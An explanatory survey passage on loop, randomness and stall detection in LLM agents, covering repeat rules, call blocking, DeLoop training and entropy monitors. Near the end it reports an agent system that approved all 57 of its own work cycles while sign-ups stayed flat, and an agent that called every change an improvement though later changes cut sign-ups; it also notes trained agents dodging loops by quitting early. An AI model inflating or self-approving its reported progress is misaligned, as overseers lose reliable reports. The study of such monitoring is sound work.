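Suppose a developer treats every loop as a prediction that the run will fail. Three measures describe how good the prediction is:

- Precision, the share of looping runs that failed, is 49/103, or 48%.
- Recall, the share of failed runs that had a loop, is 49/72, or 68%.
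- The false-positive rate, the share of successful runs that had a loop, is 54/228, or 24%.

The prediction is correct for 223 of the 300 runs (74%). Predicting success every time would be correct for 228 (76%). A loop is still evidence of failure, because the failures are concentrated in the looping runs.

Stopping every run at its first repeat would save the remaining steps of 103 runs, but the agent would complete 174 tasks instead of 228. If a completed task is worth V and the rest of a looping run costs C on average, stopping pays only when 103C is greater than 54V. For a task worth $10, the rest of each looping run would have to cost more than $5.24 on average. This assumes that nobody restarts the stopped runs.

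In a test with Qwen3-8B, the researchers ended a run when a detector flagged the agent as stuck. Steps per task fell from 15.00 to 13.08, but the success rate also fell, from 25.1% to 21.7%. Stopping early therefore didn't reduce the total number of steps per completed task, which stayed at about 60.

A loop is a much more precise warning for that model, since 85% of its looping runs failed, but 68% of its runs without a loop failed too. Almost any signal will have high precision for an agent that usually fails, so precision means little without the failure rate of the remaining runs.

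In some settings, repetition and failure almost always occur together. *Stop Going in Circles* counts repeats for Jev, a fast model that chooses from a list of allowed actions without writing out any reasoning. The count starts when Jev takes the same action in the same state for the third time. The table compares the published counts for three text games with the Gemini result.

| Agent and tasks | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
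|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, CodeGym | 48% | 68% | 24% |
| Jev, household tasks | 68% | 100% | 13% |
| Jev, finding things with a map | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Jev, cooking | 86% | 96% | 13% |

Jev solved all 36 of the map tasks in which it made no such repeat, and only 3 of the 64 in which it made one. The stricter rule probably explains part of the difference from Gemini, since it ignores a single needless repeat. The agents' own behavior also contributes. In every map or cooking run that reached the limit of 100 actions, at least half of Jev's last 20 actions were repeats, whereas Gemini often left its loops and solved the task. Precision measured on one agent is therefore a poor guide to how the same kind of rule will perform on another.

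### Near-duplicates and other kinds of repetition

Since the exact rule misses 23 of Gemini's 72 failures, a developer might want to count looser kinds of repetition as well. Chen and colleagues measured four:

- A near-duplicate uses the same tool with different arguments, and either the result is identical or the arguments differ only slightly.
- Alternating arguments means calling a tool with one set of arguments, then another, then the first again.
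- A redundant observation is a result that the model can already read in its history, word for word, from a different action.
- A productive repeat is the same call with a new result.

The table shows how often each kind of repetition occurred in Qwen3-8B's runs and how it related to failure. The odds of failure are the number of failed runs divided by the number of successful ones. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of failure are twice as high in runs with that kind as in runs without it.

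| Kind of repetition | Runs, complete history | Runs, compressed | Odds ratio of failure, complete history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 28.6% | 57.0% | 1.62 |
| Near-duplicate | 75.7% | 77.9% | 0.68 |
| Alternating arguments | 3.3% | 3.4% | 3.10 |
| Redundant observation | 52.3% | 56.3% | 0.69 |
| Productive repeat | 30.0% | 39.2% | 2.00 |

Near-duplicates were more common in successful runs than in failed ones. In the server task, for example, an agent that marks (3, 0) and then (3, 1) has changed only one digit, but it is working through the grid as it should. Given the overall success rate of 31.7%, the odds ratio implies that about 66% of runs with near-duplicates failed, compared with 74% of the others. A rule that flagged near-duplicates would flag about 80% of the successful runs, and the runs it flagged would fail slightly less often than average. A rule that flagged redundant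 observations could also flag useful steps, because two different checks can return the same text, such as "no errors", and both can be worth making.

Alternating arguments had the highest odds ratio, 3.10, but occurred in only about ten of the 300 tasks. In ten tasks, that ratio means about nine failures, compared with the seven that would be normal for this model. Two extra failures are too few to support a rule, and a detector based on this signature would miss nearly all failures.

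The result for productive repeats is harder to interpret. By the same calculation, about 78% of runs with a productive repeat failed, compared with 64% of runs without one. For exact repeats, the figures are about 75% and 65%. Repeats that returned something new were therefore at least as strongly linked to failure as repeats that returned nothing new.

Task difficulty could produce both the productive repeats and the failures, so the repeats themselves may not be harmful. For example, a grid with many servers requires the same search many times, with a new result each time, and also gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026), which generates training data for agents that use tools, treats a repeated read as useful if something has changed since the last one. A developer who chose rules only by how well they predict failure could stop agents for checking their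 work.

Task difficulty may also explain part of the link between exact repeats and failure. The odds ratios compare runs with and without each kind of repetition but don't adjust for task difficulty or run length. They are associations, so removing the repeats might not prevent the failures. Chen and colleagues made Qwen3-8B's choices more random, which might help if an agent's choices lose variety before a loop. Its loop rate rose from 57.3% to 63.3%, but its success rate also rose, from 25.1% to 29.3%. The gain of about 13 tasks may be partly chance, since it comes from a single pass through the tasks, but the result doesn't fit the idea that more loops always mean more failures.

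### Refusing the repeated call

The most direct way to prevent repeats is to refuse to run duplicate calls. In one experiment, the program did this and returned the earlier result with a warning. The share of runs in which Qwen3-8B executed a loop fell from 57.3% to 5.7%.

But a developer who counted only executed repeats would have missed how little else changed. In 71.3% of runs, the model proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. Steps per task went from 15.00 to 14.71 and success from 25.1% to 25.3%. The agent also used slightly more tokens, because it still had to write out every call that the program then blocked.

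Blocking is also risky because the program has to block or allow a call before the call returns a result. If it relied on the call alone, an agent that had just marked a server and searched again would receive the old server from the program's records.

Refusing repeated actions worked better in *Stop Going in Circles*. When Jev was about to execute an action for the third time in the same state, the program chose Jev's next-best action instead. Success rose from 39% to 62% on the map tasks and from 54% to 66% in the cooking game. Jev scores every allowed action, so the program always has an alternative. Qwen3-8B has to write a new call after a refusal, and it often writes the same one again.

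The cooking results also show how forcing a different action can cause harm. An agent stuck in a loop isn't ruining ingredients, but a new action might. Without the intervention, 43 games ran out of actions and 3 ended in a loss, for example because the agent had ruined an ingredient. With it, 21 ran out of actions and 13 ended in a loss. The net effect was 22 fewer games that ran out of actions, 12 more wins and 10 more losses.

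On the map tasks, choosing the next-best action cut excess repeats from 5,462 to 42. Handing control to a stronger model for up to two actions left 282, but success reached 97% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the stronger model. The handoff worked better despite leaving more repeats because the stronger model could plan a way out, while choosing the next-best action only ruled out one action at a time.

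### Training a model on its own loops

DeLoop, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, changes the model instead of the program around it. It takes training examples from the agent's own runs. Each example has three parts:

- x, the history just before a repeated call
- y⁻, the repeated call, which the model should learn to avoid
- y⁺, the first later action in the same run that is neither a repeat nor the same call, which the model should learn to prefer

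In the server task, x ends just before a repeated search, y⁻ is that search, and y⁺ is the call that marks the server as visited. If the agent never leaves the loop, there is no y⁺ and the method skips the example. Nobody has to label the actions or know whether the run succeeded. For Qwen3-8B, 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs came from runs that failed.

The training method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

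loss = −log σ(β × [r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]), where r(y) = log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to action y after history x, and π₀ is the same probability in the original model. So r(y) measures how much more likely training has made the action. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference in r affects the loss. The loss falls when the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the repeated one.

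Both actions in the pair matter. The loop rate was 37.7% when Qwen3-8B was trained only to imitate the preferred actions, and 41.9% when the repeated call was paired with a random action from the history. Training on the full pairs reduced the rate to 6.1%. The next table compares the models before and after training, all with histories summarised once they exceed 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Loop rate | Success | Steps per task |
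|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

Loops fell sharply in every model, but success rose clearly only in the three larger ones. Their gains of 5.6 to 7.2 points amount to about 17 to 22 more tasks out of 300. All three already solved at least 37% of the tasks, so they may have been better able to use the steps they no longer wasted. Size may not be the main reason, since one of the three is barely larger than the two that gained little. The 14B and 32B models regained about four fifths of the success they had lost to compression.

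Training changed what the model proposed, which the blocker did not. The share of runs in which Qwen3-8B proposed repeating an earlier call fell from 69.8% to 13.6%. The model also became better at choosing which calls to repeat, with the share of repeated calls that returned something new rising from 30% to 70%.

### Looping less by doing less

An agent that submits an answer at once never loops. Chen and colleagues give a simple argument for why a low loop rate can come from this kind of inactivity. Suppose that after compression the agent can't tell which actions it has already taken, so each new action has at least a probability δ of being a repeat. If it takes W actions on average, it will make at least δW repeats. To keep the average number of repeats at or below ε, it must therefore satisfy

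W ≤ ε / δ

With δ = 0.2, an agent limited to 0.1 repeats per task can take at most half an action on average after compression. It can take more only if it gets better at recognising what it has already done, which lowers δ.

Some versions of the training did produce agents that hardly acted. With a higher learning rate, Qwen3-8B took only 1.60 steps per task, and its success rate fell to 19.3%, below the untrained model's 25.1%. Its loop rate also fell to 0.7%, the lowest of the settings tested, so choosing a version by loop rate alone would have selected this one.

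The main version also ends the task early more often. The researchers compared each model's next action at 250 points where the untrained agent had looped. After training, repeated calls fell from 15.6% to 6.0% of these actions, while submitted answers rose from 3.6% to 24.0%. The action that had originally broken the loop did not become more common (20.8% before training and 19.2% after). So the model learned to avoid the repeat, but often by submitting an answer instead of taking the missing step.

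Finishing early doesn't necessarily hurt performance. On 164 tasks, the trained agent answered within four steps on average. It solved 30.1% of them in 2.7 steps, and the untrained agent solved the same share in 13.0 steps. The extra ten steps brought no measurable benefit, though a modest benefit is possible because the uncertainty is about six percentage points either way.

Shorter runs also don't account for the whole reduction in loops. After training, the loop rate among runs of 11 to 20 steps fell from 69.1% to 29.2%, and the share of actions at steps 10 to 14 that were repeats fell from 32.8% to 7.0%. The tasks that still take many steps after training may differ from those that did before, but these comparisons suggest that the agent takes fewer actions and repeats a smaller share of them.

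Results from other kinds of tasks are another reason to measure success separately from looping. A version trained on additional pairs from household and terminal tasks looped in 10.1% of CodeGym runs and solved 30.3% of the tasks. In AppWorld, its loop rate was 40.9%, down from 73.7% before training, but its success rate also fell, from 7.0% to 5.8%. A version trained without the CodeGym pairs still looped in 55.3% of CodeGym runs, almost as often as before training, but it solved 31.3% of the tasks, more than either version that had learned to avoid loops there.

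## Randomness: a puzzle-solving agent and terminal agents

The agents described so far get stuck because their choices vary too little. An agent can also press buttons or run commands at random, without any plan. A rule that counts repeats catches such an agent only when the agent happens to repeat itself, and how likely that is depends mostly on how many actions it can choose from.

### How often random actions repeat

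Suppose an agent picks every action independently and with equal probability from k possible actions. Three consecutive actions are identical if the second matches the first and the third does too. Each match has a probability of 1/k, so the probability of both is 1/k². A run of T steps contains T − 2 stretches of three consecutive steps, so the expected number of identical stretches is

E = (T − 2) / k²

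The stretches overlap, but expected values can be added even when events are not independent. For 100 steps, the expected total is about 6 with four possible actions and 0.04 with fifty. The table gives the same calculation for other rules, ignoring the results of the actions.

| Rule | Expected matches, 4 actions | Expected matches, 50 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in a row | 6.1 | 0.04 |
| 4 in a row (OpenHands) | 1.5 | 0.0008 |
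| 5 in a row (Gemini CLI) | 0.4 | 0.00002 |
| same action within 5 steps (Roitman) | 74 | 9 |

An agent that presses four arrow keys at random for 100 steps has a more than 99% chance of pressing the same key three times in a row at least once. A detector with a threshold of three would therefore flag it, but would also flag a sensible player walking down a corridor, so the flag doesn't show that the agent is acting at random.

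An agent with a shell can write a practically unlimited number of commands, so random commands almost never match each other. An agent issuing random commands could use up its whole step budget without being flagged. Roitman's rule would flag an agent choosing randomly among fifty actions about nine times in 100 steps, but it also flags the healthy coding run.

Both situations occur in ARC-AGI-3, the set of games from the Cursor report. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes games with four arrow keys and others where the agent can click any of 4,096 positions. With random clicks, the expected number of identical triples in 100 steps is about six in a million.

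Language models don't choose with equal probability, even when told to. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,024 times to pick one of four servers with equal probability. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked one server 70.0% of the time and another 29.7%. When the probabilities are unequal, the formula becomes (T − 2) × Σpᵢ³, where pᵢ is the probability of action i. An agent with Gemini's preferences would produce about 36 identical triples in 100 steps, instead of the 6 expected from equal probabilities.

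Those requests were independent, whereas an agent sees its history. When Gu and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all its earlier picks from a list of ten numbers, it tended to avoid the most recent ones, which makes repeats rarer than they would be by chance. The formula therefore shows what a repeat rule can catch by luck, but doesn't predict how often a real model will repeat itself.

### Comparing states and measuring progress

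A record of the states an agent has visited can reveal wandering that a count of actions misses. Rudakov and colleagues' program hashes each game picture and stores which actions it has tried there and where they led. A detector could use such a record to count how many of the last 50 actions reached a new state. In a small maze, a random agent keeps revisiting squares, so this number falls even if the agent rarely presses the same key three times in a row.

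The program first hides the status bar, which shows how many steps remain. Otherwise the picture would change after every action and no two states would match. A changing duration similarly keeps OpenHands from detecting a loop.

Using this record to choose untried actions also worked better than acting at random. With a limit of 4,000 actions per game, the program solved 19 levels across six games, compared with 9 for a random agent. But the record has to be complete. In the official evaluation, a bug left some actions that restarted the level marked as untried, so the program kept choosing them in a loop.

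An agent can keep reaching new states without making progress. For example, a shell agent that creates files with random names reaches a new state at every step. A detector therefore needs a measure tied to the task, such as the number of passing tests. In ARC-AGI-3 the only such signal is a completed level, and even a good player may go a long time without completing one. A completed level is strong evidence against random play, because *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) set a design standard that random play should solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts.

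### Aimless agents in practice

Documented cases of aimless behaviour look quite different from random choice. *BrowserForge* (2026) sorts 100 runs of a small web agent by how they went wrong. In 29 runs, the agent clicked the same position at least four times with no change on the page. In 22, it went back at least three times, which the paper calls aimless back-navigation, and 20 ended with at least five scrolls in a row. Simple rules can catch all three patterns because each category is defined by repeated actions.

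Only 11 runs in the sample ended with a proper finish, but the same agent succeeded at 33% of the benchmark's tasks. If the sample is representative, about 22 of the other runs completed their task, and some of those were probably among the 71% that contained these patterns.

An agent can also look random while following a mistaken theory. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays. In one game, Opus 4.7 clicked around because it believed in a timer that did not exist. In another, GPT-5.5 switched between treating the game as Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. Both models scored below 1%. A repeat rule would miss much of this behavior, and a randomness test might too, because each action made sense under the model's theory at the time.

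The strongest models have since largely overcome this problem in these games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9% with OpenAI's own system for managing its history. In that setup, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

Even agents without a task don't behave randomly. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports that agents settled into patterns characteristic of each model in 18 runs without an assigned goal.

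### A robot and a puzzle box

Randomness in what an agent observes can sometimes help it. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (May 2026) had OpenAI's o1 choose actions for a robot arm working on a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. Each part has two positions and may block others, and the model has to discover which parts block which by trying actions. It succeeds if it moves the target part within 20 steps.

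The model received either colour images, images with depth information, or an exact written description of every part's position. It solved 8 of 10 trials with each. It reached that level after 11 steps with colour images and 15 with the exact description, although it misjudged the result of an action far more often with images (21.7% of steps versus 4.9%). Ten trials are too few to conclude much from the difference in speed, but the result suggested that perception mistakes might be useful.

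To test this, Zenkri and Brock simulated the puzzle with GPT-4o and exact written descriptions. With a fixed probability, the program reported the opposite of what an action had done, such as that a part had moved when it had stayed still. The puzzle itself was unaffected. They tried seven probabilities from 0% to 60%, with 30 trials each. Success rose from 23.3% without false reports to about 66% when 40% of the reports were false, then fell.

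A likely reason is that accurate reports can keep a loop going. If the agent pushes a blocked part, nothing moves, so it faces the same state as before and may choose the same parts again. A false report that the part moved changes the history and can lead the model to try something else.

When 40% of reports are false, a report of "moved" or "did not move" carries at most about 0.03 bits of information, compared with up to 1 bit for an accurate report. GPT-4o therefore did best when it had almost no reliable feedback, which suggests that it was using accurate feedback badly.

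### Finding long repeated sequences

Zenkri and Brock define a loop as a sequence of three or more actions that occurs at least twice in the same trial, any distance apart. This definition catches cycles that an agent repeats after doing something else, which the short windows used for desktop agents can miss.

Their method first lists all the repeated sequences. It then chooses occurrences that don't overlap and together cover as many actions as possible. Suppose the agent moves the four parts in this order:

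A, B, C, D, B, A, B, C, D, C

The sequences ABC, BCD and ABCD each occur twice. Choosing both occurrences of ABCD covers eight of the ten actions, while either shorter sequence would cover only six. Longer trials have many possible combinations, so the researchers choose which occurrences to include using integer linear programming, a standard method for finding the best set of yes-or-no choices. No action may belong to two chosen occurrences.

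About 80% of trials without false reports contained a loop. This share was about 26% lower at a false-report rate of 40%. Across the simulations, success rates tended to be lower when a larger share of trials contained loops (correlation −0.69).

### What the correlation does not prove

The definition counts many sequences that could arise by chance. A trial of 20 random choices among four parts has 18 stretches of three consecutive actions, which form 120 non-overlapping pairs. Each pair matches with probability 1/64, so a random trial averages about 1.9 matching pairs. Most full-length random trials would therefore count as having a loop, even though the agent was not repeating a plan.

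The length of a trial also affects the number of matches. Ten random choices contain only 15 such pairs, which gives an average of 0.23 matches. An agent that solves the puzzle early has fewer chances to repeat a sequence. This alone would produce a negative correlation between loops and success, even if loops did no harm.

Some of the loops may also be productive repeats, since it makes sense to try the same three parts again after moving the fourth.

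False reports might also improve success in another way, such as by making the agent try more parts, and reduce loops only as a side effect. Zenkri and Brock therefore call loops a candidate explanation. A direct test would keep the reports accurate, prevent only the repeated sequences and measure success. Chen and colleagues ran something close to this test in CodeGym, where their call blocker removed most executed repeats but barely changed success. The result could still differ in the puzzle, because a blocked agent there has only three other parts to choose from.

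The simulation also can't explain the robot results directly, because it used a different model. Zenkri and Brock acknowledge that both models are now well behind the state of the art.

### Entropy as an early warning

The puzzle study finds loops after they have happened. Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, tried to predict them from how predictable the agent's next action was. They measured this with entropy:

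H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability that the model chooses action a next, and the sum covers all possible actions. If four commands are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. An agent can have low entropy before it has repeated anything, because entropy reflects what it was likely to do as well as what it did.

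Nobody can list every command that an agent might write, so Duan and colleagues derive the entropy from the probabilities that the model gives to individual tokens. They compare the values from a recent window with values from runs that did not loop, using a Mann-Whitney U test. The test works as follows:

1. Pair every recent value with every value from the loop-free runs.
2. Count the pairs in which the recent value is higher, with a tie counting as half. This count is U.
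3. Compare U with half the number of pairs, which is what to expect if the two groups have the same distribution.

Five recent values and ten loop-free ones make 50 pairs. U counts the pairs in which the recent value is higher, so it should be around 25 if the agent's randomness hasn't changed. If U is only four, the agent has become unusually predictable. A result that far from 25 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The test uses only the order of the values, so one extreme value can't dominate the result.

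The 1% applies to a single test on independent values. An agent's consecutive steps are related, and a monitor that repeats the test after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. The result is better used as a score, with a threshold chosen from real runs. The loop-free runs among them should involve similar work, because an agent formatting a long table may be predictable without being stuck in a loop.

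Duan and colleagues found that entropy began to fall tens to hundreds of turns before repetition started. A rule that triggers only after four identical actions can't give this warning. Falling entropy fits an observation in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which studied repeated text in answers to mathematics problems. As a model repeats a passage, it assigns a higher probability to continuing the repetition, which makes the loop harder to leave.

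A warning before the loop may still come too late to save the task. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of terminal agents. The decisive mistake typically came at step 7, and half of the runs were beyond recovery by about step 12. Only 15% of the failed runs then consisted mainly of repeating the same approach. The researchers also had a model read unfinished runs and judge whether they were already beyond recovery. The model caught at most 28.8% of the runs that were, typically with no advance warning. Predicting failure is a different problem from predicting a loop, so these results don't contradict Duan and colleagues, but they limit how many failures a loop warning could prevent.

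Computing the entropy signal requires the model's token probabilities. A developer who runs an open model can read them directly, but one who uses a commercial service can get them only if the service provides them. A rule that compares calls doesn't use these probabilities, so it works with any model.

### When variety rises instead

Entropy can also be computed from an agent's past actions, without token probabilities. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) compute it from how often each tool occurs in the last five calls. They interpret high entropy as a breakdown into disorganised behaviour. Their threshold is 1.711 bits, and the entropy must also be higher than it was five steps earlier. Three tools can produce at most 1.58 bits, so the rule requires at least four different tools in the window.

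This measure could detect the random agent that repeat rules miss. If an agent chose uniformly at random among the six working tools in that study, about 56% of five-call windows would exceed the threshold. But an agent working normally would also exceed it by listing a folder, reading a file, writing a change, running the tests and reading another file.

The rule fired most often for two of the best models in the study. On the longest tasks, it flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, but none from several much weaker models. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to ambitious strategies that get out of control, including repeated calls to one tool with slightly different arguments. But such calls would lower this kind of entropy, because it is calculated only from tool names. A simpler explanation for at least some flags is that capable agents use more tools.

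### Raising the temperature or summarising the history

Once a monitor flags a possible loop, the program can try to make the agent less predictable by raising the temperature, which makes unlikely choices more probable. At temperature τ, each probability pᵢ becomes proportional to pᵢ^(1/τ). In the example with one command at 97% and three at 1%, treating each command as a single token, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of the 97% command to 77%. The chance of choosing it five times in a row falls from 86% to 26%.

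Duan and colleagues tested an adaptive temperature and, separately, replacing the history with a summary. The table gives the share of runs that looped.

| Model | No intervention | Adaptive temperature | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Raising the temperature reduced loops by 14% and 40% in the two models, relative to the original rates, compared with 8% and 30% for summaries. Neither remedy removed most of the loops. Duan and colleagues favour summaries despite the smaller reductions because they better preserved task success for strong models.

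In CodeGym, summaries caused loops by removing the record of finished actions. But a summary can also remove a long series of similar actions that makes the model more likely to continue the pattern. Which effect is stronger probably varies from run to run.

Evidence on temperature from other settings is mixed. Pipis and colleagues found that higher temperatures largely removed repeated text, but that the smaller models still wrote much longer answers than their larger teacher model. They explain this with a case in which the model can't distinguish the right next step from several wrong ones. Suppose it gives 30% probability to restating a known fact and splits the other 70% equally among five possible next steps, only one of which is right. Each of the five gets 14%, so a model that always takes the most likely option restates the fact every time. Random sampling lets it leave the loop,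 but it still picks the right step only 14% of the time, so they call temperature a stopgap.

In CodeGym, making Qwen3-8B's choices more random increased both loops and success. Gu and colleagues found that at very high temperatures, models often stopped answering in the required format. An agent that did this would produce tool calls the harness could not execute.

Randomness also wastes actions if the agent already has a reasonable way to explore. *OPINE-World* (2026) tests this on 25 ARC-AGI-3 games, with 400 actions per game. The full system, which directs its exploration towards what it hasn't yet learned, completed 141 of 183 levels. Without this directed exploration, it completed 115. A version that instead replaced a tenth of its planned action sequences with exploration of a random object completed 106.

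## Stalls without repetition: an agent that approved its own work

An agent can also stall while working in an orderly way, with every action new and apparently sensible. Counting repeats or measuring randomness doesn't detect this kind of stall. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, describe a case that lasted six weeks. In a separate experiment, they test how far different evaluators mistake such a stall for progress.

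### Six weeks of approved work

An agent system worked on a consumer web service in cycles. In each cycle, one agent set the direction and others did the work. The system then used its own record of the conversation to judge whether to accept the cycle. A cycle could pass only if it produced a new way of analysing the problem.

The system evaluated 57 of its 61 cycles and accepted all 57. Meanwhile, visits, sign-ups, payments and search listings stayed flat or at zero. The system identified the stagnation, but writing about it could count as another new analysis, so it kept going.

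Comparing actions would not have helped, because the acceptance rule required each cycle to contain something new. This encouraged the system to vary its work, so it was unlikely to make five identical calls in a row while writing 57 different analyses. A rule that searches the whole run, like that of Chen and colleagues, might have matched a routine step, such as opening the sign-up records and finding zero again. Even then, the useful evidence would have been the number of sign-ups rather than the repeated call.

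The operators later gave the decision to a separate program that read the outside records. It rejected a cycle if those records showed no activity and the agents had not produced a result such as a saved code change or a live web page. The agents had to read the rejection at the start of the next cycle. They promptly switched from writing analyses to releasing changes.

Park and Choi offer this case only as motivation, because one deployment without a comparison can't establish a cause. The agent's switch to releasing changes also doesn't show that sign-ups increased, and a useless code change would have satisfied the new rule.

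### Three evaluators for the same agent

In the experiment, an agent edits a small web app to get as many sign-ups as possible. It can change the landing page, the sign-up steps and the marketing text. A program that the agent can't access simulates the users. The program calculates the probability of signing up from four features of the app: whether the page has a clear sign-up button, how large the page is, how many steps there are and how long the text is. It applies that probability to a group of simulated users that stays the same throughout a run, so the number of sign-ups changes only when the app does.

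In each cycle the agent makes one change, and an evaluator decides whether it stays. Park and Choi compared three evaluators:

- Self-approval accepts any cycle in which the agent edits files and gives a reason.
- The judge is a stronger model that reads the files, the exact changes, the agent's summary and its own past verdicts, but not the sign-up count. Its instructions tell it to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions.
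- The outside check accepts a change only if simulated sign-ups rise.

Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles. The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups failed to rise in 30 of them. The table converts the published rates into numbers of changes. The sign-up figures are averages over three runs, and the starting average was 33.3.

| Evaluator | Failed changes accepted | Improvements accepted | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
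|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-approval | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outside check | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The outside check uses the same count that defines success, so it makes no mistakes by definition. The findings are in the other two rows. Self-approval filtered out nothing, and the judge did only a little better than chance. Picking nine of the 18 changes at random would include at least five of the eight improvements about 32% of the time.

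The judge wrongly accepted a new headline section with a list of benefits, which reduced sign-ups by 23 because it made the page larger. It also wrongly rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups, because it judged that they had broken some links.

One run with self-approval shows how a stall can follow real progress.

| Cycle | Change | Sign-ups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 33 |
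| 1 | remove two early steps | 47 |
| 2 | new headline and a clear button | 95 |
| 3 | remove a verification step | 104 |
| 4 | add praise from users above the button | 98 |
| 5 | add an email field to the landing page | 97 |
| 6 | add a quotation from a named customer | 91 |

All six changes are different, so a repeat rule flags none of them. The agent reported all six as improvements, but sign-ups rose after each of the first three and fell after each of the last three.

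### What the outside check changed

The outside check helped by removing failed changes, so the next cycle started from the best version so far. It did not lead the agent to propose better changes: ten of 18 proposals failed under every evaluator. When Park and Choi told the agent only whether the check had accepted its change, without the sign-up numbers, the final average was 110.0 instead of 113.0. The verdict alone therefore seems to provide most of the benefit, though three runs are too few to rule out a modest effect from the numbers.

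A second task tested whether the judge was a poor evaluator. The agent had to meet five written requirements that anyone could check by reading the files, such as exactly three sign-up steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge made no mistakes on this task, while half the cycles accepted by self-approval achieved nothing. This is good evidence that the judge failed on the first task because it lacked the sign-up count.

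The size of the gap elsewhere is uncertain, because Park and Choi wrote the simulator and its settings determine how often a plausible change backfires. They point out that in real online experiments, by some reports, about two thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to help. They also changed their main measure. The original plan counted an accepted change as a mistake only if sign-ups stayed exactly the same. By that definition, the evaluators made no mistakes on the first task, because every failed change they accepted had reduced sign-ups. The new definition is more sensible, and Park and Choi report the results under both, but this was a small pilot with one agent model.

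### Measuring progress over time

To detect a stall directly, a program needs a number that rises when the agent gets nearer to its goal. Let m(t) be that number after step t. A simple plateau rule compares the best value in the last N steps with the best value before them:

flag at step t if max m(last N steps) − max m(earlier steps) < ε

Here ε is the smallest gain that counts. With m as the sign-up count, N = 3 and ε = 1, the rule flags the run above after cycle 6, because the best value since cycle 3 is 98, below the earlier best of 104. If m were the number of approved changes, it would rise by one in every cycle and the rule would never flag the run.

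Roitman lists among the signs of stagnation a flat task measure and a plateau in the score from a verifier, which is a program or model that rates the work. The score is itself a task measure if the verifier runs the tests, but if the verifier only reads what the agent has written, the score can keep rising during a stall, just as the judge in the experiment approved changes that lost sign-ups.

The window has to match how quickly the measure responds. Suppose a healthy website gets one sign-up every ten days on average, and sign-ups arrive independently. It will get none in about 25% of two-week periods, but in only about 1.5% of six-week periods. Two weeks without a sign-up would therefore be weak evidence of a stall, while six weeks would be strong evidence. A coding agent can run its tests after every edit, so its measure can respond within minutes.

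### Forty files and forty analyses

An agent repairing a failing test is working properly if it reads 40 different files and then makes one correct edit at step 41. It is stalled if it writes 40 different analyses of what might be wrong and none of them helps.

| Method | 40 files, then the edit | 40 useless analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Five identical calls | no flag | no flag |
| Limit of 20 reads without an edit | wrong flag | no flag |
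| Similar text in consecutive steps | wrong flag possible | probably no flag |
| Model that scores novelty | probably no flag | no flag |
| Passing tests, flat for 20 steps | wrong flag at step 20 | flag at step 20 |
| Passing tests, flat for 50 steps | no flag | flag at step 50 |

Counting identical calls does not distinguish the two runs. The rule in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) requires five calls with exactly the same arguments, and even reading a new part of the same file restarts the count. A limit on reading gets both runs wrong, because it stops the useful search in the first and misses the analyses in the second. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes a narrower rule that flags agents that reread the same material without making an edit. This rule would let the first run continue, but it would also miss the second.

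Comparing text can also get both runs wrong. Suppose the first agent writes "I will read cart.py to find where the price is set" and then repeats the sentence with "orders.py". The two sentences share 10 of 12 distinct words, or 83%, so the 75% rule from *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* flags a healthy search. Two analyses with different theories would share far fewer words, so the rule would not flag them.

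Roitman's version uses cosine similarity, with a threshold of 0.95. A model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. This can catch an agent that rewords the same idea, which word counts may miss. But it still doesn't measure whether any of the ideas is useful.

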